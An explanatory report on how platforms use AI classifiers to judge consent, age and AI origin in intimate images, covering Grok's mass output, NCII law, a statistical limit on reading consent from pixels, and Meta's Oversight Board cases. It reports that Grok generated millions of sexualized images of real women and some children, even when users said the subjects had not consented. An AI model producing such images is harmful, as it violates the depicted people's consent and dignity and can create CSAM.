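# Using AI classifiers to judge consent and context in intimate imagery

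## What the systems are asked to judge, and what they can see

Platforms that host pictures, and companies whose AI models make them, constantly have to decide what to do with sexual and nude images. They need to know whether the person in the image consented to it, whether AI made it, and whether the person is a minor. People cannot look at every upload, so automated systems make the first decision and often the final one. Much of the difficulty arises because the picture contains only some of the facts these systems need.

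An intimate image is a photo or video, real or made by AI, that shows a person nude, nearly nude or in a sexual act or pose. Laws and cultures differ on what counts as intimate. *Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) Abuse* (Matlach, Oehmig and von Bredow, 2026) mentions documented cases in which people used AI tools to remove the hijab from pictures of Muslim women. A nudity filter would pass most such pictures, no matter how serious the violation is for the woman.

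Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means intimate images taken, made or shared without the consent of the depicted person, the real person whom the image shows or imitates. The poster is the account holder who uploads or shares the image, and is sometimes also the depicted person. Matlach and colleagues define consent as informed, voluntary and specific agreement, which a person can withdraw at any time. So a picture that a couple took consensually becomes NCII if one of them posts it after a break-up without the other's consent, even though the image itself is unchanged.

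Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of a person under 18, and under most laws consent is not a defence. A synthetic image is one that AI generated or altered. Nudification uses AI to turn a picture of a clothed person into a nude or sexualized image of them.

The three questions affect one another. If the person is a minor, consent is irrelevant. If the image is synthetic, consent may matter a great deal because the image shows a real woman's face, or it may not arise because the woman does not exist. Many intimate images are lawful pictures of adults who posted them on purpose, which a platform may allow or forbid as it likes.

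### From upload to appeal

When someone uploads a photo to a typical large platform, software computes a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same after small changes such as resizing. Before other users see the photo, the software compares this code with the codes of images that people have already judged abusive. If there is a match, the platform usually blocks the upload without further checks.

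Most photos match nothing and go on to a classifier, a model that scores each photo, usually from 0 to 1, for a category such as nudity. The platform sets a threshold above which the system acts, and may well set two. For example, it might automatically remove everything above 0.98, send anything between 0.80 and 0.98 to a human moderator, and leave the rest alone. The moderator applies the platform's written policy to decide whether the image stays up, comes down or goes behind a warning screen. The platform may also close the poster's account and report suspected CSAM to the authorities.

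The poster can appeal, which means asking for a review of the decision, and so can someone whose report did not get the image removed. The depicted person can also file a removal request, which asks the platform to take the image down. Regulators expect platforms to have most of these processes. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, recommends measures including complaints processes that users can easily find, moderation teams with enough staff and training, and systems that remove illegal content swiftly once the platform is aware of it.

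A classifier can score only the categories its makers trained it on. Some platforms and researchers now also use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. A platform can give the model the written policy, the image and the caption, and ask whether the post breaks the policy.

### What a classifier scores

Hive's *Visual Moderation*, the documentation for a commercial classifier, describes a model with many "heads", each of which makes a separate classification. These cover subjects including nudity, sexual activity, underwear, swimwear, sex toys and cleavage. Two umbrella classes cover explicit images and merely suggestive ones. A score represents the model's certainty that the image meets Hive's definition of the class.

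A Hive score of 0.99 for female nudity means that the picture almost certainly shows what Hive means by female nudity. It is not the probability that the post breaks a rule, and Hive leaves it to each customer to decide which classes matter. Hive gives the example of a platform that allows swimwear but wants to catch other suggestive content. The platform could allow images that score above 0.9 on both "suggestive" and "female swimwear", and flag all other images that score above 0.9 on "suggestive". It would then allow a beach photo that scores 0.95 on "suggestive" and 0.97 on "female swimwear", but flag an underwear photo that scores 0.95 and 0.03.

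The sexual content classes do not include consent, synthetic origin or age. Some heads deliberately put photorealistic AI images in the same class as photographs. Age is used only to exclude images. Several of the newer heads, including those for breasts and genitals, put images of people who are clearly minors in the negative class, along with images that lack the content the head detects. A low score from one of these heads therefore does not mean that an image is harmless, and a platform needs another system to detect CSAM.

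Hive's definition of "sexual intent" depends partly on an image's origin. It exempts a suggestive pose if the image showed no nudity before it was modified, and some exposed body parts if the image is non-pornographic in origin. Someone with the original file could apply that rule, but the model receives only the edited copy and has to rely on features that correlate with the image's origin.

### Three layers of evidence

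The evidence falls into three groups. The first is the image itself. The second is the material around it: the caption, the comments, the account's history and, where a chatbot made the image, the conversation that produced it. The third is the facts that only the people involved know, such as what a woman told her partner when he took the picture, or how old she was that day.

An image classifier like Hive's uses only pixels. A VLM can also use the surrounding material if the platform provides it, which is an engineering decision and, when the material is a private conversation, also a privacy decision. No model can access facts known only to the people involved until one of them discloses something, and even then the platform has only a claim that may be false.

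Information that a classifier cannot see may later become visible to it. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) quotes a woman who wrote on X on 5 January 2026, about a sexualized image of herself, "I didn't give you my permission". Her refusal was private until she posted it on the platform, where software could have picked it up.

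Each layer's usefulness depends on the question. Pixels carry some information about age, though a birth date would be better, and they may carry traces of AI generation, but they carry very little information about consent. This also affects how to read statistics on abusive images, because machine counts include only what a machine can score.

### The Grok episode

The largest public case so far shows both the scale of the problem and the difficulty of counting it. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X, which xAI also owns. A user can tag that account under someone else's photo and ask for a change, and the altered picture appears in public. In late December 2025, users began asking in large numbers for pictures of women and children with their clothes removed or replaced by bikinis. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and interest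 rose sharply. Conger and colleagues count more than 4.4 million images from Grok between that day and 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, produced the best-known estimate of how many of Grok's images were sexual. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, were sexualized, which scales up to about three million. The sample also included 101 sexualized images of children, which scales up to a little over 23,000. According to Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, CCDH labelled the images with a VLM, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and people then checked every image of a child by hand. The site gives the model's F1 score as 95%. F1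 combines the share of flags that were right with the share of true cases the model found.

The three million figure depends on a broad definition. CCDH counted images of anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on 101 pictures. Sampling error alone would allow anything from about 19,000 to 28,000. The manual check could remove false positives but could not find children the model had missed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. This treats a central estimate as a minimum and replaces CCDH's category of sexualized images with a legal category that may not cover all of them.

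*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report from the research group AI Forensics, uses an earlier sample of 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January, mostly before the peak. Bouchaud had a small Google VLM answer the same questions about each image: whether it showed a person, of what apparent gender and age, whether in minimal attire, and whether a public figure. About 53% showed people in minimal attire, and a manual check of 100 images found proportions consistent with the model's. About 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, a group that includes 18-year-old adults and innocent pictures. Bouchaud reviewed that group by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the collection, compared with CCDH's 0.5% for sexualized children. The dates, definitions and models all differ, and any of these could explain the gap.

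In another count, Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. Their deliberately cautious estimate is 41% of posts, or 1.8 million sexualized images of women. In Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over a single day. CCDH's total averages about 11,400 an hour over its whole period. These figures are fairly close for such different methods, and it seems safe to conclude that Grok produced millions of sexualized images.

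None of them measured consent. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* relays CCDH's warning that it had not examined the original photos or the prompts and had not determined whether anyone consented. CCDH's definition would count Musk's own bikini picture as sexualized, although he plainly did not mind it. Hive's example rule for a platform that allows swimwear would let nonconsensual images through, because it would accept a bikini picture whether the woman had dressed that way herself or a stranger had asked Grok to do it.

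The surrounding material provides much more evidence. In Bouchaud's separate collection of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the user was not the author of the original post. Words such as "her", "remove" and "bikini" were prominent in the image requests. The 97.5% figure covers every kind of request, including ordinary questions, so it is not a rate of non-consent. But a stranger's public request to remove a woman's clothes is strong circumstantial evidence that she did not consent. A later academic study examined the Grok conversations themselves.

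X restricted image creation through the Grok account to paying users on 8 January, and said the following week that it would block requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit material.

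### What regulators have done since

Within days, France, the UK, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil were investigating, TechSpot reported. Ofcom, the UK regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January into whether X had assessed the risks of its service, protected people in the UK from NCII and CSAM, and taken illegal content down swiftly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom judges whether the platform's systems were adequate and leaves rulings on individual images to the platform.

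By mid-October, Ofcom's investigation had reached the stage of deciding whether X met its duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The same article, citing Reuters, reports that Grok had still generated sexualized images of people when users said outright that the subjects had not consented. Missing evidence cannot explain those images, because the users had told Grok there was no consent.

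The European Commission's investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the law on the duties of online platforms, was still open on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle notes that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Targeted and Ignored* that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removal, whereas the US and the UK now require platforms to take down AI-generated NCII within 48 hours. They add that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, which are not subject to the EU's strongest duties.

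Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate imagery of an identifiable person without "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent", as quoted in Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated CSAM, and fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Providers must build in adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design and abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Both of these work on the picture and the prompt, but the legal test depends on whether the depicted person consented. When the ban took effect, the Commission demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep such apps from spreading, according to Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake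 apps takes effect* (2026). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began.

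## Why consent cannot be read from an image

Most laws on intimate images, including the EU's ban on nudification systems, depend on whether the depicted person agreed, but definitions of agreement vary. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which made publishing NCII a federal crime, defines consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation or coercion. Equality Now's *Viewing Consent Through a Digital Lens* lists further circumstances in which a yes does not count, including emotional manipulation and dependence on the other person.

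Consent depends on what a person knew, wanted and later decided, none of which a camera records directly. Consent is informed if the person knew what would happen to the picture, and voluntary if nobody pressured her into agreeing. Consent obtained through sextortion is therefore not voluntary. Matlach and colleagues describe sextortion as coercing someone into providing intimate images or threatening to share them to force compliance. Consent is also specific, so it covers only the use she agreed to, and revocable, so she can withdraw it later.

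### Four separate permissions

A person decides separately whether to let someone photograph her, let one other person have the picture, let it be published, and let someone alter it with AI. Citron and Franks (2014), in *Criminalizing Revenge Porn*, describe "Jane", who let her boyfriend photograph her naked because he assured her that only he would see the pictures. After they broke up, he posted them on a "revenge porn" site with her contact details. Strangers began writing and calling, many of them wanting sex. The police told Jane they could do nothing because her state's harassment law required a course of conduct, and a single post did not qualify. The state also allowed people to publish a nude photo if the subject had agreed to be photographed, even on the promise that it would stay private. Her ex-boyfriend might have faced prosecution if he had photographed her secretly.

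Citron and Franks point out that, outside sexual matters, hardly anyone treats sharing something with one person as permission to share it with others. People who give a financial adviser sensitive information are not allowing the adviser to pass it to strangers. The TAKE IT DOWN Act now provides that neither consenting to the creation of an image nor sending it to someone establishes a person's consent to its publication.

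Consent to publication does not cover alteration either. A woman who posts a holiday photo agrees to let the public see it, not to let a stranger have Grok undress her in it. The Act makes publishing a realistic AI forgery a separate offence, and for adults one element of it is the depicted person's lack of consent. For authentic photos of adults, the test is less direct. Prosecutors must show, among other things, that the publisher knew or should have known that the person depicted had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone made or obtained the image. They must also show that the person had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting. A moderator who had only the file could rarely check these facts about the image's history.

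### The identical-image argument

The argument against reading consent from pixels is short enough to set out in steps.

1. Two identical image files can differ in whether the depicted person consented to their publication.
2. A classifier that receives only the file has to give identical files the same answer.
3. Whatever it answers about such a pair, it is therefore wrong about one of them.

The same reasoning gives a limit for larger groups. Take a set of posts that all contain the same visible evidence, and let *q* be the share of them that is non-consensual. Suppose a classifier flags each post with probability *p*. An ordinary classifier treats them all alike, so *p* is 0 or 1, but values in between cover a system that adds some randomness. It wrongly flags a share *p*(1 − *q*) of the posts and wrongly passes a share (1 − *p*)*q*:

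error rate = *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*)

This error rate is a straight line in *p*, so its lowest point is at one end. The error rate is *q* if the classifier flags nothing and 1 − *q* if it flags everything. No classifier can do better than the smaller of the two, min(*q*, 1 − *q*), which statisticians call the Bayes error.

Now take 1,000 indistinguishable images, 50 of which someone shared without consent, so that *q* is 0.05.

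| Policy | Consensual images flagged | Non-consensual images missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag none | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Flag 100 at random | 95 | 45 | 140 |
| Flag all | 950 | 0 | 950 |

The figures for random flagging are expected averages. Doing nothing produces the fewest errors and is 95% accurate, but it helps none of the 50 people. Precision, the share of flagged images that are true violations, is 5% whether the platform flags a hundred images or all of them. A platform that considers a missed violation far worse than a wrongful removal could reasonably choose the last row, but it would fail the people whose consensual images it removed.

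Changing the threshold does not help, because a perfectly calibrated classifier would give all of these images a score of 0.05. That score would be correct, but it would not separate the 50 from the 950.

### How well the premises hold

In ordinary use, the same intimate image can be shared both with and without consent. Qin, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) interviewed people about sharing intimate images for *Did They F***ing Consent to That?*, and one participant had been sending the same three pictures to new recipients for eight years. If one recipient uploaded a picture to a public forum without permission, the file could be identical to one the participant had willingly sent to somebody else that day. People who sell intimate images face this problem constantly, because the picture on a creator's paid page and the copy on a pirate site may be the same file. A picture that stays online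 also looks the same after the person in it withdraws consent.

The second premise holds for any program that has only the file to work with. Real copies are often imperfect. A screenshot may have a border, and repeated compression leaves traces, which could suggest that several people have shared the picture. This evidence is weak, because people also screenshot and resend their own pictures. The limit applies even to imperfect copies, as long as the visible evidence leaves *q* between 0 and 1.

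A better objection is that some images do contain evidence about consent. Matlach and colleagues count upskirt photos and recordings made in bathrooms and changing rooms as NCII. The angle of a shot may make it obvious that the camera was hidden, and a sleeping person cannot consent at that moment. For such images *q* may be close to 1, and a classifier that recognized them would do real good. But adults sometimes stage such scenes or agree to them beforehand.

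Visible evidence of this kind is mostly useful for showing that someone probably did not agree to the photograph. A smile at the camera is little evidence that she agreed to publication, and it does not even establish that she posed freely. Citron and Franks note that intimate images frequently result from an abuser coercing a reluctant partner.

Weaker cues can still correlate with abuse. Suppose a feature such as poor lighting appears in 40% of the non-consensual images and 10% of the consensual ones. Of the 1,000 images above, 20 non-consensual and 95 consensual ones would have it. An image with the feature would then be about 17% likely to be non-consensual, more than three times the original rate. A platform could use this to decide which images moderators should review first. But flagging all 115 would still be wrong about five times in six, and flagging none would still produce the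 fewest errors, the same 50 as before. A cue lowers the minimum number of errors only if it makes abuse more likely than not for some of the images or, where abuse is already the likelier answer, less likely than not.

If a classifier treated an amateur look as a sign of missing consent, it would wrongly flag ordinary people who share their own pictures, while professional pornography passed.

### Would a more capable model escape the limit?

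A better model can get more information from the same image. It may detect a concealed camera that an older classifier missed, and so distinguish images that the older one could not tell apart. Current classifiers probably make more errors than the pixels make unavoidable, so there is room for this kind of improvement, but only up to the limit of what the pixels contain.

A person may decide whether to allow publication of an intimate photograph a year after it was taken, so the image does not record that decision. A model could estimate from the picture how often people in similar pictures agree to publication, but however intelligent it was, it could not determine what this particular person decided.

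A model can do better with new facts, which posters sometimes supply. *Understanding the Complexities of Responsibly Sharing NSFW Content Online* (2025), a study of sexual posts on Reddit, found several signs of non-consent in the text around images. Some posters asked others to identify the person pictured, some referred to leaks or hacking, and some wrote things like "She doesn't know I'm posting this". Suppose that captions like these accompany 20 of the 50 non-consensual images and 2 of the 950 consensual ones, both posted by couples acting out a fantasy. Flagging those 22 images produces 2 wrongful flags and misses the 30 violations whose captions gave no such sign, so the total falls from 50 errors to 32.

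Even a whole conversation may not show whether the person depicted consented. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined 1,526 conversations on X in which users asked Grok for intimate imagery and it complied. An annotator sorted them by how the user referred to the person in the picture. Users presented themselves as that person in 57 conversations and wrote about someone else in the other 1,469 (96%). The researchers conclude that the vast majority were probably non-consensual, which seems right. They also stress that wording is only a proxy for consent. A user writing about a partner may have the partner's permission, and someone who writes "me" may be lying.

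An agent with web access could also look for earlier copies of the image, or ask the poster and the depicted person. Asking would work only if the agent found the right person and she was willing and free to answer truthfully. A record of consent could also be attached to the file itself. In *Consent in the Age of AI* (DiResta, Klonick and colleagues, 2026), the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles discusses cryptographic watermarks that could do this, and warns that they depend on platforms keeping and respecting the attached data. If an ex-partner copies the file, he also copies the record. Her agreement to the photograph would not cover his upload, so the record would have to specify who may publish the image and where.

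### Contextual integrity

Much of the trouble comes from asking whether someone consented without asking what they consented to. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), frames the question more fully by tying the protection of privacy to the norms of the setting in which people gather or pass on information. Under this theory, people can share information without losing privacy. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness has lost none, but she would if the doctor told her employer.

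Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any flow of information by five things: its subject, sender, recipient, the type of information, and a "transmission principle". This last is the condition on which the information passes, such as in confidence, for payment or because the law requires it. The subject's consent is one such condition among many. Jane's case looks like this:

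| | What Jane agreed to | What her ex-boyfriend did |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Jane | Jane |
| Sender | Jane | Her ex-boyfriend |
| Recipient | Her boyfriend | Anyone visiting the site |
| Type of information | Nude photos | Nude photos with her contact details |
| Transmission principle | For his eyes only | Open to everyone |

The pixels contain the nudity and perhaps a face that identifies Jane. The other rows contain almost everything that went wrong. Redmiles gives a similar series of examples in *Defense-in-Depth Against Image Based Sexual Abuse*. In the first, a friend makes a synthetic video of you dancing and sends it to a group chat you belong to. In the next, the friend posts it publicly instead. Then a stranger posts it, and finally the stranger's video shows you in a sexual act. Only the last change has to be visible in the video. *More than Meets the Eye* (2025) cites earlier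 experiments in which intentions, relationships and the setting often mattered more to privacy than the objects in a picture.

Unlike a plain consent test, the theory accounts for unspoken terms, because a couple can share a norm of confidentiality without ever discussing it. It also explains why some sharing without consent is acceptable. The TAKE IT DOWN Act exempts good-faith disclosures to the police, for medical treatment, and by people seeking help after receiving an unsolicited intimate image. A rule that always required the depicted person's consent would forbid a woman from showing a support worker the picture a man had sent her.

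Judging by a group's norms can leave out the wishes of the particular person. If most people in a group of friends think it fine to pass around a phone showing an intimate picture, their norm permits something that the woman in the picture may never have accepted. Nissenbaum answers that analysts must also judge the norms themselves, by the interests of those affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. She still begins with a presumption in favour of established norms, and acknowledges the objection that norms may be established because they suit the powerful.

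Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, argues that this flexibility would favour companies over individuals in court, since companies can afford to argue about norms case after case. He also cites critics who think that careful analysts could apply the theory to the same facts and disagree, and others who think it fails to account for vulnerable people. The last criticism is serious for intimate images. One of Qin and colleagues' participants took extra care with images because a former partner was closeted and came from a conservative religious family, a risk that a norm based on what most people mind would not reflect. The theory is safest here when used to work out what a person's consent covered, and it should replace that consent only in narrow exceptions like those in the Act.

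Software that applies the theory needs someone to supply the facts. *MPCI-Bench* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle personal information, includes an instruction that asks whether a given sender should share an image of a given subject with a given recipient under a given transmission principle. The test supplies all four. On a platform, much of that information would have to come from the poster, and an abusive poster has reason to lie. Someone must also decide what the norms are. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls the theory "a distant ideal" partly for this reason. Laws do not always match the norms people live by, and surveys of individual preferences may miss the collective side of privacy.

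### What people who share intimate images agreed to

Surveys and interviews are the best evidence of what people think they are agreeing to when they share intimate images. Qin and colleagues cite estimates that as many as eight in ten US adults share such images, and that one in six reported in 2022 that someone had distributed theirs without consent. Both figures are proportions of people, so they don't measure what share of uploads on any platform is non-consensual.

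In *Sexting in Context*, Hasinoff and Shepherd (2014) used contextual integrity to study the norms of sexting. They gave 226 people aged 18 to 24 two scenarios about suggestive photos and asked whether the sender expected privacy and when the recipient could share the picture. They scored the answers from 0 to 7, with higher scores for stronger expectations of privacy. Of the respondents, 79% scored 6 or 7, and nobody scored below 2. The researchers recruited through group emails and Facebook, so the exact percentage deserves little weight, but such a large majority is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who send these pictures accept that they may spread. Citron and Franks quote the operator of a revenge porn site making that claim.

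Hasinoff and Shepherd also held focus groups with nine women students, who explained how the norm works. One said of couples, "The assumption is that there's a basic confidentiality." Some thought a recipient might show a picture to friends on a phone, but that forwarding it would be wrong. One of them added that most people would not be OK even with showing it. The basic norm was widely shared, but there was disagreement about how it applied to different relationships and whether it covered showing a picture as well as sending it.

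In 2022, Qin and colleagues interviewed 52 adults in 14 European countries, including 24 sex workers and 28 people who shared images for other reasons. They recruited through social media, community organizations and personal contacts, and 42% of participants had experienced image-based sexual abuse, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of experiences than of how common each one is. Participants shared images with spouses, friends, dates, strangers and paying clients. Over a third vetted recipients first, and some set rules. In established relationships, they commonly left the terms unspoken. One participant trusted their friends and saw no need to ask them to keep the pictures private.

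People who share pictures with strangers may still intend them for a particular audience. One participant, early in her transition, opened a social media account to share pictures with a network made up mostly of other trans women who had accounts for the same purpose. Someone who copied those pictures to a pornography site would be showing them to an audience she had not chosen. A platform that treated every posted picture as free for any use would overlook her choice of audience.

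Only five of the 52 participants said they were unconcerned about recipients resharing their images. Others had become resigned to it, particularly sex workers, one of whom had heard from colleagues that her photos would eventually end up on free sites. Expecting a violation is different from agreeing to it, and a legal test based on what people can reasonably expect could confuse the two. Participants also had few ways to check whether recipients had kept to the terms they were given. One had asked a former partner to delete everything after a hard break-up and did not know whether he had. Another pointed out that people trade intimate images in private groups, where the person depicted would never see them.

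People disagree about what makes the misuse of intimate images wrong. Redmiles reports in DiResta and colleagues' discussion that some commercial creators regard unauthorized resharing or editing of their work as theft, because someone else is trying to profit from it. Others regard it as both theft and a sexual violation, much as people who share images privately do.

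## The signals that platforms accept in place of consent

Moderators cannot ask everyone who appears in an image whether they consented, so platforms write rules based on facts that moderators can check, such as whether the caption mentions revenge or whether the woman pictured has reported the image. These facts are consent signals, information from outside the image that platforms accept as evidence that a person did or did not consent.

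Both the presence and the absence of a signal can mislead a platform. Someone may falsely report a picture that everyone in it was happy to share, and a woman who never learns that her picture is online will not report it. The platform also has to decide what to do with a post when there is no signal, a default that Meta and its critics have argued about for more than two years.

### Meta's test

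Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation*, the policy that covers NCII on Facebook and Instagram, sets three conditions. Meta removes an image as NCII only if it meets all of them:

1. The image is non-commercial and comes from a private setting.
2. The person in it is nude or nearly nude, engaged in sexual activity or in a sexually suggestive pose. AI-generated images count.
3. At least one accepted signal indicates that the person did not consent to the sharing.

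One accepted signal is a vengeful context, which may appear in the caption, the comments or the page title. Another is an independent source, such as a police record, a press report confirming a leak, or a survivor's representative. Meta also accepts a report from the person depicted or from someone with the same name. Meta does not explain the same-name provision in its policy. Presumably it lets a moderator compare the name on an account with a name in the post, which is far easier than establishing whose body a picture shows.

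The first condition excludes creators who sell intimate pictures of themselves, a group that suffers a lot of this abuse. If someone copies pictures from a creator's paid page and reposts them, the pictures are commercial, so Meta would need another rule to remove them.

Meta explains in its *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* policy that it removes sexual imagery by default to prevent people from sharing non-consensual or underage content. It therefore treats most outright nudity as if consent might be missing, and accepts that it will remove many pictures that adults posted willingly.

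Meta's rules differ in how much evidence about consent they require. The company explained the differences to the Oversight Board, a body it set up in 2020 to review its moderation decisions. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a decision of 23 June 2026, gives the details:

| Meta's rule | What it covers | Evidence about consent |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity | Nudity and sexual activity, real or AI-generated, with some exceptions | None needed |
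| "Derogatory sexualized photoshop" | A real person's face on a nude, nearly nude or sexually posed body | None needed, because Meta considers such images inherently unwanted |
| NCII | Private, non-commercial intimate images | One of the accepted signals |
| Unwanted manipulated imagery | Altered images of a person, which need not be sexual | A report from that person |

Meta also defines "near nude" more broadly in its NCII rule than in its other rules. Only the NCII definition includes someone wearing lingerie in a private setting. A lingerie picture may therefore break only the NCII rule, in which case the decision depends on whether Meta has a signal.

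### The Instagram case

In September 2025, an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman in a form-fitting dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. The next day, an automated system for detecting potentially harmful posts likely to go viral flagged the video, but Meta did not prioritize it for human review. A few days later, two users reported it as pornography. Meta did not prioritize those reports either, and nobody reviewed the appeal that one of the users then filed.

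That user took the case to the Board, explaining that the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend without her consent. The friend had already closed her account, and the poster was still making sexualized content from her image. When the Board raised the case with Meta, the company's specialists reviewed the video, found no violation and restricted it to adults.

Meta agreed that the woman's clothing counted as near nudity under the NCII rule, and said the video would have violated the policy if she had reported it herself. But she had not, and Meta told the Board it had no indication that the video showed "a real person". Because her account was closed, she was poorly placed to find the video or report it.

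The Board ordered Meta to remove the video. It found that the video appeared to be non-commercial and from a private setting, that the woman was nearly nude, and that AI-generated impersonation is non-consensual by default. It also objected that Meta had inferred she was not real solely from the lack of a report. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, and promised to do so within seven days, but it can decline the Board's policy recommendations.

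Accounts differ on what Meta knew. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review*, a submission from an organization of platform safety workers, describes the users' reports as explicit complaints about impersonation, but the Board says both users reported pornography. If so, Meta may not have heard about the friend until the case reached the Board. Meta's standard reporting form had no separate category for AI impersonation, and the Board wants the company to add one.

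The evidence behind the ruling was also fairly thin. The Board calls the video "reportedly" AI-generated. The poster had not labelled it as AI, and at the time Meta did not check videos at scale for metadata recording their origin. The Board seems to have relied on the friend's word for how the video was made and whom it showed. The friend was probably telling the truth, but the ruling doesn't give Meta a way to recognize similar videos.

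### Where the dispute began

The Board first took up the question in two cases about AI-generated nude images of women in public life, which it decided together on 25 July 2024. *Oversight Board case of Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), a case analysis by Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression, describes both. In one, a user reported an Instagram image that resembled an Indian public figure. Meta's system closed the report because nobody reviewed it within 48 hours, then closed the user's appeal for the same reason. Meta removed the image only after the Board selected the case. In the other, Meta automatically removed an image of an American woman from Facebook because it already had a copy in its bank of known images.

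When the Board asked why only one of the images had been in the bank, Meta answered that it had relied on media reports, and there had been none about the Indian woman's image. This worried the Board. AP's *Meta’s Oversight Board says deepfake policies need update* quotes its reason, which is that many victims "are not in the public eye". Press coverage is almost useless as a signal for private individuals, though it is reasonable for public figures.

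Both images broke the rule on sexualized photoshop, which requires no evidence about consent. Meta had placed that rule in its policy on bullying and harassment, although research commissioned by the Board found that people also post such images to build an audience or make money. The Board recommended moving the rule to the policy on sexual exploitation and replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual". It also recommended that Meta treat the use of AI to generate or manipulate a sexual image as a signal that consent is lacking. The Board considered presuming that all intimate images are non-consensual, but decided against it because Meta relies on automated tools, which could then have removed legitimate content on a large scale.

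In October 2025, Meta added AI-generated images to the NCII rule but put them in the second condition, which defines the images the rule covers. The Board had wanted AI generation to count towards the third condition, as a signal that the person did not consent. Under Meta's version, an AI-generated picture of a woman in lingerie can be NCII, but Meta still needs a separate signal that she did not agree to it. The Board considers its recommendation "reframed" rather than implemented.

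### Should AI impersonation count as non-consensual by default?

The Board's 2026 recommendation covers sexualized AI impersonations of real people. It is narrower than the Board's 2024 recommendation, which would have covered any AI-generated or manipulated sexual image. The Board describes the new recommendation as the least that Meta should do.

The Board's main argument concerns people who are not famous. A police record or press report could in theory help them, but they would first have to persuade the police or a newspaper to act. Charities that report images for survivors can handle only so many cases, and someone facing this abuse for the first time may not know about them. The Board concludes that, in practice, a private person can effectively establish lack of consent only by reporting the image herself. She has to find it first, and repeated searching and reporting can itself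 be traumatic.

The Board also rejects milder measures. An "AI-generated" label would correct the false belief that the video is real, but much of the harm comes from people seeing and sharing it. An age limit would still let every adult on Instagram watch it. The Board is willing to occasionally remove an image made with consent because the harm from leaving up nonconsensual ones is so severe.

Advocacy groups mostly wanted at least as much. WITNESS, a human rights organization, argues in *Consent at the Centre* for presuming non-consent even when AI imagery is based on pictures that the woman published herself, because she shared them for a different purpose. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, supported wider rules but asked for safeguards for satire, journalism and political speech, according to CADE's *Internet Freedom Foundation urges Meta Oversight Board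 to strengthen rules*.

Meta lists the recommendation as "assessing feasibility", but its answer amounts to a refusal. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026, updated 22 September) states that the new signal is not "operationally feasible" given the structure and purpose of the NCII policy. Meta objects that an AI-generated image with near nudity in a private setting isn't always non-consensual, since the person depicted may have shared it herself in what Meta calls an affirming manner. Meta enforces the NCII rule strictly because the harm is serious, and it considers removal under that rule disproportionate for an image it could hide from under-18s. It promises to keep looking for other ways to deal with such content.

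Meta's example of a woman who posts an AI picture of herself in lingerie fits the 2024 recommendation better than the 2026 one. She would have good reason to resent having the picture removed as sexual abuse. But she is not impersonating anybody, so the narrower 2026 signal would not apply to her if Meta could tell who she was.

The default reduces errors only in categories where most of the images are non-consensual. That is probably true of sexualized AI images of real people, judging by the Grok conversations discussed earlier, nearly all of which concerned someone other than the user. The non-consensual share is presumably much lower for AI-generated sexual images in general, because they include images of invented people. The Board's narrower default looks sound on these grounds, and the 2024 version is harder to defend.

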